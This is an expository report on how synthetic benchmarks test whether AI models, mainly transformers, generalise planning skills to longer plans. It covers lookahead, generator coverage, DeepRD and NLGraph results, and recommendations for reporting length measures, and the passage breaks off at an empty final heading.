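# Length generalisation of AI planning skills on synthetic benchmarks

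## What a test of longer plans is meant to show

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. A model shows length generalisation when it uses the same skill to make successful plans longer than those in its training data. Researchers study this mainly in transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Much of their evidence comes from synthetic benchmarks, which are sets of planning problems that a computer program writes at whatever length the researcher chooses. A model that plans well over five steps may or may not plan well over fifty. A synthetic benchmark can test this with little effort, provided the fifty-step problems differ from the five-step ones only in length.

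### A planning problem in miniature

A directed graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by one-way arrows, called edges. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, use this one as their opening example:

```
5 → 3 → 6
5 → 4 → 1
2 → 3
```

The start is node 5 and the goal is node 6. The start has edges to node 3, which leads to the goal, and to node 4, which leads only to node 1, a dead end. Node 2 can't be reached from the start, so its edge to node 3 is irrelevant. A model receives the five edges as a shuffled list of number pairs and has to return the path 5, 3, 6.

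*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions of the parts of a planning problem. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. Here the only fact that changes is which node the traveller occupies. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the traveller can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. To move from node 5 to node 3, the traveller must be at 5 and there must be an edge from 5 to 3. Afterwards the traveller is at 3 and no longer at 5. The goal is a condition on the final state.

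A plan is then a sequence of actions, and it is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the goal holds at the end. A plan can fail by missing the goal, as the route 5, 4, 1 does even though each move is legal. It can also fail by including an illegal move, such as going straight from 5 to the goal at 6 when no edge connects them.

Plan length is the number of actions in a solution, so the example has length 2. It doesn't measure the work of finding the solution, particularly the lookahead required. Lookahead is how many steps ahead a solver must search to tell which next action is right.

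Simple logical proofs can have the same structure as the graph. Rameshkumar and colleagues rewrite each edge as a rule about invented words, so that the edge from 5 to 3 becomes "Everyone that is inesam is imuack". The model is given that Fae is inesam and must supply the next step in proving that Fae is detmi. The correct step is "Fae is imuack", which corresponds to the correct first move in the graph, to node 3.

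### Generators, instances and distributions

A task generator is a program that samples planning problems, called instances. Its rules and settings determine the distribution, meaning how probable each possible instance is.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues, 2024) uses three generators for one task, naming the next node on the way from start to goal. All three produce directed acyclic graphs, like the example above, in which no route along the arrows returns to a node it has left. The simplest generator sets the nodes in a row, draws edges between random pairs and points every edge to the right, so that no loop can form. Another produces star graphs, with the start at the centre, several spokes of equal length, and the goal at the tip of one spoke. Removing node 2 from the example would leave a star with two spokes. The "balanced" generator builds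 each graph to require a chosen amount of search.

A chain graph is simpler than any of these. It has one node after another and no branches, like 5 → 3 → 6 on its own.

The choice of generator strongly affects how much search a test requires. Saparov and colleagues found that with random edges, most instances require a search of only one or two steps, and deeper ones become exponentially rarer. A bigger sample mostly adds more shallow instances. An evaluator who never checked the distribution of search depths could mistake a set of large graphs for hard planning problems.

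### Three claims about a model

Suppose a model returns correct paths of fifty steps. An evaluator might report any of the following:

- The model solves long instances.
- The model solves instances longer than those in its training data, which is length generalisation.
- The model solves them by a method that works at any length.

Training on long examples may be enough for a model to solve long instances. A model trained on fifty-step paths that then passes a fifty-step test has learned its training distribution, which is enough for many users. To claim length generalisation, the evaluator has to know how long the training plans were. Outsiders seldom know this about commercial models, and Rameshkumar and colleagues list the lack of training details among the limitations of their own study.

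A model can also generalise only to problems slightly longer than those it was trained on. Saparov and colleagues trained a small transformer on graphs with lookaheads of up to 12. It also solved graphs with lookaheads of 13 and 14 but did not generalise to larger lookaheads, so it had not learned a method that works at any length.

On the graph task, a solver could mark every node reachable from the start in one step, then in two, and so on until it reaches the goal, recording which first move led there. The procedure is the same however many rounds it takes. Sarrof and colleagues, building on earlier work by Huang and colleagues, make this idea precise by imagining a series of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs. If the series converges on a single algorithm, that algorithm also works beyond the training lengths.

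Their theory covers checking a supplied plan, which is a narrower task than finding one, but it shows how much length generalisation depends on the class of problem. In one of their domains, an action either adds balls of some colour to a bag or removes all balls of that colour. To check a plan, the model must determine whether the bag holds a given colour, such as red, at a given point. If the rules forbid adding red when it is already there and removing it when it is absent, the model can subtract the number of removals from the number of additions and be right whether the plan has ten actions or ten thousand. Without that restriction, counting can give the wrong answer. If red is added twice and then removed, the count is one but the bag has no red in it. The model must instead find the last action that changed whether the bag holds red.

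Sarrof and colleagues prove, under a formal model of training, that transformers can learn to check plans of any length in domains with the restriction. They also prove that some domains without the restriction fall outside this guarantee, and in such cases transformers have tended in practice not to generalise to longer inputs. *Planning with Transformers* (2026), reviewing a related line of theory, notes that length generalisation is not guaranteed even for the tasks that theory favours, and that it remains limited in practice.

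Every test has a maximum plan length, so accuracy figures alone cannot establish whether a method works at every length. How much they raise or lower the credibility of the claim that it does depends on what else the evaluator knows about the test.

### Why evaluators want a method that works at any length

Evaluators would like to predict what a model will do on tasks they lack the resources to build. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take skilled people, and timing people on long tasks takes a lot of skilled labour. Of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 suite, 31 were estimated to take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, relying on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it hires for these timings are professionals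 with about five years of relevant experience on average, so one attempt at one long task takes up a specialist's working day. From May 2026, METR warned on the same page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

METR has since published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which came out in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new task set includes work that would take people far longer. In the full title of its post, METR adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

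Cybersecurity has a similar shortage. A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or models practise attack and defence. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RangeFactory*, observe that existing multi-machine benchmarks depend on a few fixed scenarios that experts design by hand. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) similarly reports that most tasks that begin after the first break-in use small networks and fixed attack paths.

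Evaluators measure models on short tasks, or on long synthetic ones, and infer how the models would perform on long realistic ones. That inference has some basis if a model's method works at any length. If the method fails beyond some unknown length, a model that does well on short plans could fail on longer ones without warning.

The length of a test plan has to come from steps that depend on one another. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Multiplying the length by the same factor also need not add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

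### Three threats to validity

A test is valid to the extent that it measures what its users take it to measure. With generated planning problems, the trouble tends to come from one of these:

- Restricted structure means that the generator produces only a few shapes of problem, so that success leaves the other shapes untested. Example: if no plan ever adds a colour to the bag twice, a model that merely counts will pass at every length.
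- A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the generated instances without the planning they are meant to require. Example: in the graph above, node 3 has two incoming edges and node 4 has one, so "go to the neighbour with more incoming edges" finds the right move, and if the generator always builds its graphs that way the rule never fails.
- A skewed feature mix means that the proportions of task features change as plans grow. Example: if short instances offer two first moves and long ones offer four, a model that guesses the first move falls from 50% to 25%, and plan length had nothing to do with it.

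Making plans longer unavoidably changes some other features of the problems. For example, a longer path through an acyclic graph needs more nodes, so the prompt lists more edges. Sarrof and colleagues therefore treat two settings separately. In the first, the set of objects stays fixed as plans get longer. In the second, longer plans may also bring in more objects than the model saw in training.

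### Errors in both directions

Any of these faults can make a model look better or worse than it is. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, underestimating the model is probably more worrying, because a developer may release it based on the result.

A benchmark can overstate a model's planning ability if its problems need only short plans. NLGraph, a benchmark of graph problems, grades difficulty by the number of nodes. Rameshkumar and colleagues found that two reasoning models of early 2025 (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, scored 99% and 96% on its hard category. The hard graphs have at least 26 nodes, and the generator joins any two nodes with a probability of at least 0.3. In graphs this dense, almost all nodes are close together, and Rameshkumar and colleagues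 calculated that the average path is at most about 1.8 steps long. When they generated graphs that required much deeper search, the accuracy of both models fell abruptly and eventually reached zero.

Guessing can also inflate a result. In the proof version of the task, the model only has to name the next step. As the problems grew deeper, accuracy settled near 50% when there were two possible steps and near 25% when there were four, the rates expected from guessing. A reader who saw only the 50% might think the model had solved half of some very deep problems.

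Understating a model's ability is an easier mistake to miss, because a low score looks like a sober finding. Rameshkumar and colleagues also tested chain graphs of up to 1,536 steps, where the model never has to choose between branches. Accuracy still dropped quickly at large depths, but when the edges were listed in the order of travel, every model tested did almost perfectly. The researchers take this as evidence that the failures came from the models' reasoning rather than a limit on output length. The models could follow a very long chain, but failed when they had to pick each next edge out of a long shuffled list. An evaluator who had run only the shuffled version might have reported that they could not carry out long plans at all.

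Limits on output length can produce the same kind of error. Rameshkumar and colleagues describe a dispute over puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues gave to reasoning models in 2025. The number of moves needed for some of those puzzles grows exponentially with puzzle size, and Lawsen objected that a model could fail because it ran out of room to write the answer. Rameshkumar and colleagues checked why each response to their own graph problems had ended and found that the reasoning models rarely hit the limit.

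A poor generator can make a whole type of network look incapable. Saparov and colleagues trained two transformers of the same design, one on their random-edge graphs and the other on graphs from the balanced generator. The first had low accuracy on problems with a lookahead of only 5, even though its training data included some. The second was close to perfect on test sets from all three generators. Someone who saw only the first result could have wrongly concluded that a transformer of that size cannot learn to search.

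## Choosing a measure of plan length

To plot accuracy against length, an evaluator has to choose a measure of length. The number of actions is the obvious choice, but benchmark designers also sort problems by number of objects, lookahead, branching, prompt size or the time a person would need. Problems that match on one measure can differ on another, as the three graphs below do. In each, the route from start to goal takes 50 steps. The first graph is a chain with no other edges, the second adds a wrong branch of 50 steps at the start, and the third adds a wrong branch of only 3 steps.

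| | Chain | Long wrong branch | Short wrong branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in the solution | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Objects (nodes) | 51 | 101 | 54 |
| Edges in the prompt | 50 | 100 | 53 |
| Branching at the start | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Lookahead | 1 | 50 | 4 |

Sorting by number of actions would group all three together, although the first move is obvious in the chain and takes a 50-step search to find in the second graph.

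The number of actions in a plan measures how much a model has to carry out. Each action is another chance to make a mistake, so accuracy can fall with length even when the plan is easy to find.

The number of objects is the easiest setting to control in a generator. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026), for example, sorts its graphs into levels by node count, with 31 to 50 nodes at level 3 and 121 to 160 at level 6. But adding nodes does not always lengthen the plan, and can shorten it if they bring enough extra edges. Similarly, a designer can double the input size, usually counted in tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), by adding irrelevant text that leaves the plan unchanged.

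Branching determines how often a guess succeeds. With B first moves, one of them right, the rate is 1/B.

The time a person takes to complete a task can also be used for tasks with no underlying graph, such as those METR rates. On a generated graph, it would include time spent reading and copying as well as searching, and someone would have to time people on every size of problem.

### Computing lookahead

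Saparov and colleagues define lookahead by comparing the right path with the wrong ones. Let P be the path from the start to the goal, and let S₁, S₂ and so on be the paths from the start that share no other node with P. With |P| and |Sᵢ| as the lengths in steps, the lookahead is:

```
L = min( |P|, max |Sᵢ| )
```

In other words, a solver can stop searching when it reaches the goal or when the longest wrong path runs out, whichever comes first.

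Rameshkumar and colleagues compute lookahead with a breadth-first search in their benchmark, the Deep Reasoning Dataset (DeepRD). Each round of the search reaches the nodes one step further out and labels them with the first moves that lead there. The search stops when it reaches the goal, or when some first move appears in the labels of every node in the current round, because every remaining route then begins with that move. The number of rounds is the lookahead.

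On a chain, the first round reaches a single node with a single label, so the search stops there. The lookahead is therefore 1, however long the chain is. The formula gives no value for a chain without an added convention, because there is no wrong path to measure.

The report's opening example has two branches, 5 → 3 → 6 and 5 → 4 → 1, with the goal at 6. The first round of the search reaches nodes 3 and 4. The second reaches 6 and 1, and the search stops with a lookahead of 2 because 6 is the goal. The formula also gives 2, because both paths have two steps.

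If we remove the edge from 4 to 1, the formula gives 1, the length of the wrong path. The search still gives 2, because it takes another round to establish that node 4 is a dead end. In graphs made of separate branches, the search gives one more than the formula whenever every wrong branch is shorter than the right path. The table above uses the search.

Lookahead covers only the first move, but a long route may have later junctions, each with its own lookahead. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) uses star graphs because they have a single decision point, and treats graphs with more junctions as combinations of stars.

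The definition also assumes a solver that works forwards. In the second graph of the table, the lookahead is 50 for such a solver but only 1 for a solver that works backwards from the goal. The backward solver never has to choose, because every node on the correct path has just one incoming edge.

Finally, the definition assumes that the goal can be reached. If the task is to decide whether any route exists, a solver may have to follow even a chain to its end.

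### How a "hard" benchmark can be shallow

*Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced NLGraph, a benchmark of 29,370 problems in eight tasks. In the connectivity task, the model must decide whether a path of two-way edges joins two given nodes. Easy graphs have 5 to 10 nodes, medium ones 11 to 25 and hard ones 26 to 35.

Larger graphs were harder for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, Wang and colleagues' default model. With no worked examples in the prompt, it scored 84% on easy questions, 73% on medium ones and 63% on hard ones. Guessing would score 50%. But the paths in the hard graphs are probably very short.

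NLGraph's generator joins each pair of nodes with the same probability, p. For random graphs of this kind with N nodes, Rameshkumar and colleagues take the average path length from a standard formula, in which γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577:

```
average path length = (ln N − γ) / ln(pN) + 1/2
```

The smallest and sparsest graphs they assume for the hard category, with 26 nodes and an edge probability of 0.3, give:

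```
ln 26 − 0.577  = 2.681
ln(0.3 × 26)   = 2.054
2.681 / 2.054 + 0.5 = 1.805
```

The values are smaller for larger or denser graphs in the category. A search never needs more rounds than the number of steps to the goal, so the expected lookahead is also at most about 1.8.

A rough check gives nearly the same answer. A direct edge joins about 30% of node pairs. For the rest, the chance that at least one of the other 24 nodes links the pair in two steps is 1 − 0.91²⁴, or about 90%. So more than 90% of all pairs are within two steps of each other.

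The connectivity graphs may have been sparser than Rameshkumar and colleagues assumed when they used an edge probability of 0.3. Wang and colleagues balanced their questions so that half the pairs are unconnected. With 26 nodes and that edge probability, only about one pair in 3,700 would be unconnected, so the generator would have had to discard millions of candidates to find enough of them. The conclusion still holds at an edge probability of 0.1, where the formula gives only about 3.3 steps.

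### What DeepRD found

Rameshkumar and colleagues asked models for the full path, instead of a yes or no, on the hard NLGraph category. GPT-4o scored 75% and DeepSeek's V3 scored 79%, while the reasoning models o3-mini and R1 scored close to 100%. DeepRD tests the same models on much deeper problems.

Its lookaheads range from 2 to 800, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches at the start and ten instances for each combination. The generator creates a correct route with as many steps as the lookahead, then adds wrong branches of about the same length. It attaches further nodes at random, undoing any addition that changes the lookahead. It then shuffles the node numbers so that they can't be used to identify the route, and keeps only graphs with exactly one route to the goal.

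Accuracy fell to zero for V3 and GPT-4o, and at longer lookaheads for the reasoning models too. All of them failed at shorter lookaheads when there were more branches. Rameshkumar and colleagues place the drop at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200. They could afford to run the larger o3 at only a few settings. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, it scored 10% with two branches and zero with more.

With only ten instances per combination, a model able to solve a quarter of such problems would still solve none of the ten about 6% of the time. Scores stay at zero across many neighbouring settings, so the collapse is real, but its exact position is uncertain.

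It is harder to say what caused the collapse, because several measures rise together in DeepRD. The correct route grows with the lookahead, and the number of nodes grows with the lookahead times the branching. A graph with a lookahead of 800 and 16 branches has at least 12,801 nodes, and some of these prompts exceeded what the model providers would accept. (The researchers did not count those refusals as errors.)

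The chain graphs have a lookahead of 1, and the models did much better on them than on graphs with two branches. This suggests that search accounts for part of the collapse. But accuracy still fell on long chains unless the edges were listed in order, so part of the difficulty also comes from shuffling the edges, which neither lookahead nor the number of actions measures.

R1's written reasoning also supports this. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 cases at lookaheads of 300 or more in which R1 wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15 of them, it had overlooked a necessary edge partway along the path.

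### Plateaus at chance

Accuracy fell sooner in DeepRD's proof version, where the text is longer than the edge list. The accuracy of R1 and o3 began to collapse somewhere between lookaheads of 10 and 64.

The plateau at the guessing rate, 1/B, comes from scoring only the next step. The full-path score has no such floor, because a model that guesses the first move correctly still has to produce every later edge. When B = 2, a model that cannot search can therefore score 0% on the full path and 50% on the next step.

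Guessing can also distort a ranking. GPT-4o had the highest apparent accuracy on the proof problems, and its answers averaged fewer than ten tokens. Rameshkumar and colleagues suspect that answering so briefly led it to guess more often. V3 wrote long justifications and scored lower, but there is no evidence that it was worse at searching.

A simple correction rescales the score so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect accuracy as 1:

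```
corrected score = (accuracy − 1/B) / (1 − 1/B)
```

Correcting for guessing turns an accuracy of 60% into a score of 0.20 with two branches and 0.47 with four. The correction removes the advantage of having fewer options to guess from, but it assumes that a model which can't find the answer picks each option equally often.

### Newer models

The models tested on DeepRD date from 2024 and 2025. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) ran a related test on eight models released in 2026, from the GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and Qwen3.5 families. Its graphs consist of real citations among papers published since April 2026, and a path may follow a citation in either direction. The prompts, which are up to 200,000 tokens long in most experiments, contain the papers' reference lists among unrelated material.

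The test varies several measures separately. Depth, the number of papers on the path from source to target, ranges from 4 to 32. Component size, the number of papers in each connected cluster, ranges from 100 to 250. Tran and Saparov also attach a decoy path to each end of the true one, so working backwards from the target takes as much search as working forwards.

On yes/no questions with a depth of 4, the seven models tested scored between 88% and 100%. At depths of 16 and 32, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models scored between 50% and 58%, close to chance, because they answered "no" almost every time. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised 93% of the connected pairs at depth 8, 15% at depth 16 and 5% at depth 32, and was right about every unconnected pair at all three depths. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher overall, with 85% at depth 16 and 67% at depth 32. Its errors at depth 32 were wrong "yes" answers, as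 it recognised every connected pair but only 36% of the unconnected ones.

Multiple-choice questions can hide the same habit. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 68% when it had to choose the one reachable paper out of four. Tran and Saparov then added a fifth option, "none of these papers is reachable", which was never the correct answer. Luna's score fell to 14%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%.

The measure that best predicted accuracy depended on the question. When the models had to count all the papers reachable from a source, depth had no consistent effect, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 79% with 100 papers in the component to 25% with 250. Four of the eight models never got a count right. Lengthening the prompt from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens made no statistically significant difference to the accuracy of the two models tested, but with only 50 questions at each of the longer sizes,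 the test could have missed a moderate effect.

The same depth can require quite different amounts of work in two different generators. That some models of 2026 fail at a depth of 16, instead of a lookahead of 100, therefore doesn't show that they search less far than those of 2025. GraphNIAH's prompts are also very long, and most of its runs used the models' low reasoning-effort setting. A higher setting raised Luna from 38% to 48% but did not reliably help the other two models tested.

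### Comparing the numbers with real tasks

Rameshkumar and colleagues measured lookahead and branching in several large real networks, including ConceptNet, which stores everyday facts, and collections of citation and biomedical links. They treated each pair of nodes as a possible question. In two of their datasets, a large knowledge graph and a pool of 24 smaller collections, a lookahead of 100 is at the 99th percentile, so nearly all pairs are easier than the problems on which the models failed. The branching results are less reassuring, because seven branches is at the 75th percentile and some networks have nodes with thousands.

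They also looked at NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs with a median length of 16 lines and a 75th percentile of 32. Next-step accuracy on DeepRD collapsed at lookaheads of roughly 16 to 32.

These percentiles are a poor guide to how often a model would fail in use, because people don't ask about random pairs of nodes, and their questions may be shallower or deeper than the average pair. The proof comparison is weaker still, because it uses the number of lines as a stand-in for lookahead. A 32-line proof may contain many obvious steps and one that takes a long search.

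In a further test on real proofs, the models had to find a line that the researchers had altered. Accuracy fell sharply as proofs got longer, but it also fell on unaltered proofs, where the right answer was "no error". Some of that decline may come from noise in the dataset.

Access to tools also matters, because a model that can run code could solve the graph version with a short search program, however large the lookahead is. DeepRD's results are for models reasoning in text.

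### A rule for choosing and reporting

The right measure of plan length depends on what the benchmark is meant to show. A test of whether a model can carry out long plans should vary the number of actions and keep the lookahead low, as a chain does. A test of whether it can search far ahead should vary the lookahead and keep the number of actions fixed, which the third graph in the table allows. If the right route stays at 50 steps and the wrong branch grows from 3 steps to 50, the lookahead rises from 4 to 50. Adding unreachable edges to the smaller graphs can keep every prompt the same length. For counting questions, and for yes/no questions where the answer may be "no", the measure should be the number of objects a solver has to visit.

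Whichever measure goes on the axis, report the following at each level:

- the number of actions in the shortest solution
- the lookahead, with the method and direction of search
- the branching at the start and the score expected from guessing
- the number of objects, and how many of them can be reached from the start
- the prompt length in tokens and the order in which it lists the facts
- the number of instances and the scoring rule, with separate scores for "yes" and "no" where they apply

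If two of these measures rise together at every level, as actions and lookahead do in DeepRD's branching graphs, the results can't show which one caused a drop in accuracy, so the write-up should name both.

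## Generators that leave out kinds of structure

A task generator can produce endless problems that all have the same structure. Two path-finding instances have the same structure if their graphs are isomorphic, meaning that renaming the nodes turns one graph into the other, and the renaming also matches start to start and goal to goal. If every long plan has the same structure, an evaluator can measure plan length correctly and still learn very little about planning in general.

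### Counting the instances of one shape

A star with two arms of four nodes each has nine nodes, counting the start at the centre. If the generator names them from a list of 50, it has 50 choices for the first node, 49 for the second, and so on down to 42 for the ninth:

```
50 × 49 × 48 × … × 42 = 909,171,781,056,000 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁴
```

Shuffling the eight edges multiplies the number of possible prompts by another 40,320. But every prompt poses the same problem of finding the arm that ends at the goal and following it for four steps. Lengthening both arms to forty nodes adds one more graph shape.

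Random names are useful because they expose memorisation. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports that some small transformers trained on star graphs with randomly permuted node names memorised their training graphs, and their accuracy on new graphs stayed at chance. A model that does well on new star graphs has done more than memorise answers, but it may have learned to handle only stars.

### Structures a generator may omit

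| Structure | Example | What it demands of a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Dead ends | A branch stops short of the goal | Look ahead before choosing, or back up and try another branch |
| Merging branches | Two branches lead to the same node | Recognise a node it has already reached |
| Irreversible actions | A door locks behind the traveller | Check the consequences first, because no later action can repair a mistake |
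| Several routes | Two valid plans reach the goal | Keep to one plan, and compare them if the task asks for the shortest |
| Interfering subgoals | Take a parcel out of a room and lock the room | Find an order in which one subgoal doesn't block another |

Merging branches can make a problem much harder for some solvers. If a path splits in two and rejoins twenty times in a row, the graph has only 61 nodes but over a million routes through it. A solver that remembers which nodes it has visited has little work to do, but one that follows every route separately will probably never finish.

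Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, point out that most proofs that a model can learn path-finding cover only trees, where at most one path joins any two nodes and there is little need for search. General directed graphs can also contain cycles and dead ends, so a solver has to track visited nodes and decide when to turn back.

Changing a generator's settings cannot add some kinds of structure, so including them requires a different task. Simple path-finding, for example, has one goal, and only the traveller's position changes, so subgoals cannot interfere with each other.

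Hand-designed benchmarks can have similar gaps. Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, analysed 30 common planning domains, including all those from the first four international planning competitions. Many planners of the time estimated the distance to the goal by assuming that actions never make a fact false. This estimate misses a dead end if the goal is reachable under that assumption but not in the actual problem. Hoffmann proved that 24 of the 30 domains contain no dead ends of this kind, so a planner could do well on most of these benchmarks without being able to handle them. In 12 of those 24 domains, the search method of one leading planner would need only polynomial time if its estimates were ideal.

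### Three generators compared

Saparov and colleagues compared the three generators described earlier, which they call naïve (random edges), star and balanced.

The naïve generator gives each new node one parent with probability 5/8, or two, three or four parents with probability 1/8 each, and picks the parents at random from the nodes already placed. It then picks a start and a goal at random, and discards the graph if no path joins them. These rules can produce any acyclic graph in which no node has more than four incoming edges, so in principle the generator omits very little. But it rarely produces graphs that need a deep search. Saparov and colleagues sampled 10 million graphs of 41 nodes and describe lookaheads above 6 as possible but "astronomically unlikely".

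The star generator varies the number and length of spokes uniformly, which makes long searches common. But there are only 118 distinct stars with at least two spokes and at most 41 nodes. In a training run of 883 million examples, each would appear more than seven million times on average, so a "held-out" star is new only in its node names and the order of its edges.

For a chosen lookahead L, the balanced generator builds a correct path of L steps and attaches one or more wrong branches, each L or L + 1 steps long, to the start. So far, the start is the only node without an incoming edge, which a model could use as a clue. The generator therefore adds a chain leading into the start, then more nodes with up to three parents and three children each. These extra nodes can merge branches and create new routes.

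For each generator, Saparov and colleagues trained a small transformer with six layers and a hidden dimension of 16 (the size of the network's internal representation). Each model saw 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes. A fourth model saw only balanced graphs with lookaheads of up to 12. The researchers then tested the models on new examples:

| Training graphs | Result |
|---|---|
| Naïve | Low accuracy at larger lookaheads, including some that occurred in training |
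| Star | Reasonable on balanced graphs, worse on naïve ones |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | Close to perfect on all three kinds |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | Also solved lookaheads of 13 and 14, but none larger |

The second row is the clearest sign that structure matters separately from depth. Naïve graphs contain merging branches and edges into the start, which stars never have. They mostly need less lookahead than stars, so a model trained on stars would do well on them if depth were the only difficulty.

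### The algorithm inside the model

Saparov and colleagues also studied how the trained models reached their answers. A transformer moves information between positions in its input through attention operations. They changed the strength of individual attention operations to see which ones affected the answer, then altered parts of the input to see what information each of those operations relied on. From the results, they reconstructed the computation behind the answer to each of 2,000 test inputs.

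They found that the model searches from all nodes at once. For each node, it stores a set of other nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If the model has stored that node 3 is reachable from node 1, and node 5 from node 3, the next layer can record that node 5 is reachable from node 1. The reach of the search can therefore double with each layer. This "path-merging" algorithm accounted for almost all the examples they examined in the trained models, though they say the models may also use other methods. When they applied the same analysis to an untrained model, they did not find the algorithm.

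Ma and Sojoudi prove a similar growth rate. They show how to build a transformer with k layers, for any k of at least 3, that looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead while it writes out a search. Adding a seventh layer to a six-layer model increases the lookahead from 9 steps to 17.

Path-merging has no fixed limit in principle, but the model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 stopped at 14 because it often merged smaller sets than it could have. Saparov and colleagues explain that the model had more layers than its training graphs required, so training did not push it to learn the most efficient merges. Finding a general algorithm inside a model is therefore weaker evidence of length generalisation than it sounds, because the model may carry out the algorithm only as well as its training problems required.

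### Failure on larger graphs

When the graphs were larger, the models often failed to learn even the ones they were trained on. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on balanced graphs of increasing maximum size, using 14 random initialisations for each size. After 236 million examples, the share of models that had reached 99.5% training accuracy shrank towards zero as the graphs grew. With the maximum fixed at 31 nodes, they found no clear relation between model size and the amount of training needed to solve the task.

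Letting the models write out intermediate steps helped only partly. In one version, the model predicted the next node in a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backs up. Three layers were enough for every graph size tested, but learning still became harder as graphs grew. Larger models learned from fewer examples, but the extra computation per example cancelled the benefit.

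These models were all small, and the researchers say that much larger models, or other training methods and designs, might do better. They mention looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that such models transfer from short paths to longer ones, and from sparse random graphs to denser ones. These results are encouraging for length generalisation, but in both experiments the training and test graphs come from the same family.

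### How a change of structure can reverse a verdict

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to predict which nodes of a 20-node graph are connected. The training graphs joined each pair of nodes with probability 0.08. On new graphs from the same generator, the models got almost every graph completely right. On graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, or of two separate clusters in which every node was joined to every other, they got almost none completely right.

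The test graphs were no larger than the training graphs, and a simplified two-layer transformer can in theory handle the longest path in the chains, which has nine steps. The generator could have produced the two chains during training. There are 20!/8 ways to label them, each with a probability of 0.08¹⁸ × 0.92¹⁷², so they would appear about once in 300 million graphs. A held-out test set from that generator would almost certainly not include them.

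The remedy was to remove training graphs that were too hard for the model. Ye, Fu and colleagues found that too many graphs with paths beyond the model's capacity pushed it towards a crude rule based on how many edges each node has. When they removed those graphs, the models learned the correct algorithm. Training data can therefore be too broad for a model, even though breadth is always useful in a test set.

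Whether a training method seems to work can also depend on the structure. Language models usually learn by predicting only the next token. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way stayed at 50% on stars with two arms, however much data they had, because the star format allows a shortcut during training. On binary trees, which branch at every step, the same method began to work and improved with more data. An evaluator who tested only stars might have concluded that next-token training cannot teach planning.

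Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, found a similar split when models had to learn a single graph from training examples instead of reading it in the prompt. The models did well on grids with few dimensions, where a node's coordinates show which nodes can be reached from it, and larger models did better still. They struggled on graphs made of many separate chains, where increasing model size brought no comparable improvement.

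### Removing relabelled duplicates

The first coverage check is to count the distinct instances, ignoring node names and the order of the edges. Standard graph software can find duplicates by testing whether two graphs are isomorphic, with the start and goal marked in each. The marks are necessary because moving the goal can change the plan. With this method, the nine-node star counts once instead of 9 × 10¹⁴ times.

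Random distractors can make one underlying problem look like thousands of different ones, so it helps to repeat the count after deleting every node that is unreachable from the start.

The same method works for planning problems that are not about graphs. In *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies*, Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2024) convert each planning state and its goal into a graph, then run existing isomorphism software. One of their examples is Gripper, in which a robot with two grippers moves balls from one room to another. The balls are interchangeable, so only the number in each place matters. With n balls there are 6n distinct states, but more than 2ⁿ if each ball has its own name, so 20 balls give 120 states instead of more than a million.

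Duplicates between the training and test sets are also worth checking for. Saparov and colleagues removed training examples that exactly matched a test example, which leaves relabelled copies in place. On the nine-node star, this filter would probably find nothing to remove, even among 883 million random prompts. The balanced model's success on naïve graphs is better evidence that it had learned more than a set of shapes, because those graphs came from a different generator.

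Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) give a good example of a stricter check in *Physics of Language Models*. Their generator, iGSM, produces school mathematics problems in which some quantities depend on others. They reduced each solution to a template by replacing the numbers, variable names and objects with standard symbols. They then split the templates between training and testing so that none appeared in both.

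They estimated the number of templates from how often randomly sampled problems share one, as in the birthday paradox. If N templates are equally common, a sample of m problems should contain about m²/(2N) matching pairs. If some templates are much more common than others, there will be more matches and the estimate will be lower. This is useful because rare templates add little to a test. They estimated that problems with 21 operations have at least 90 trillion templates.

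### Tabulating structures by length

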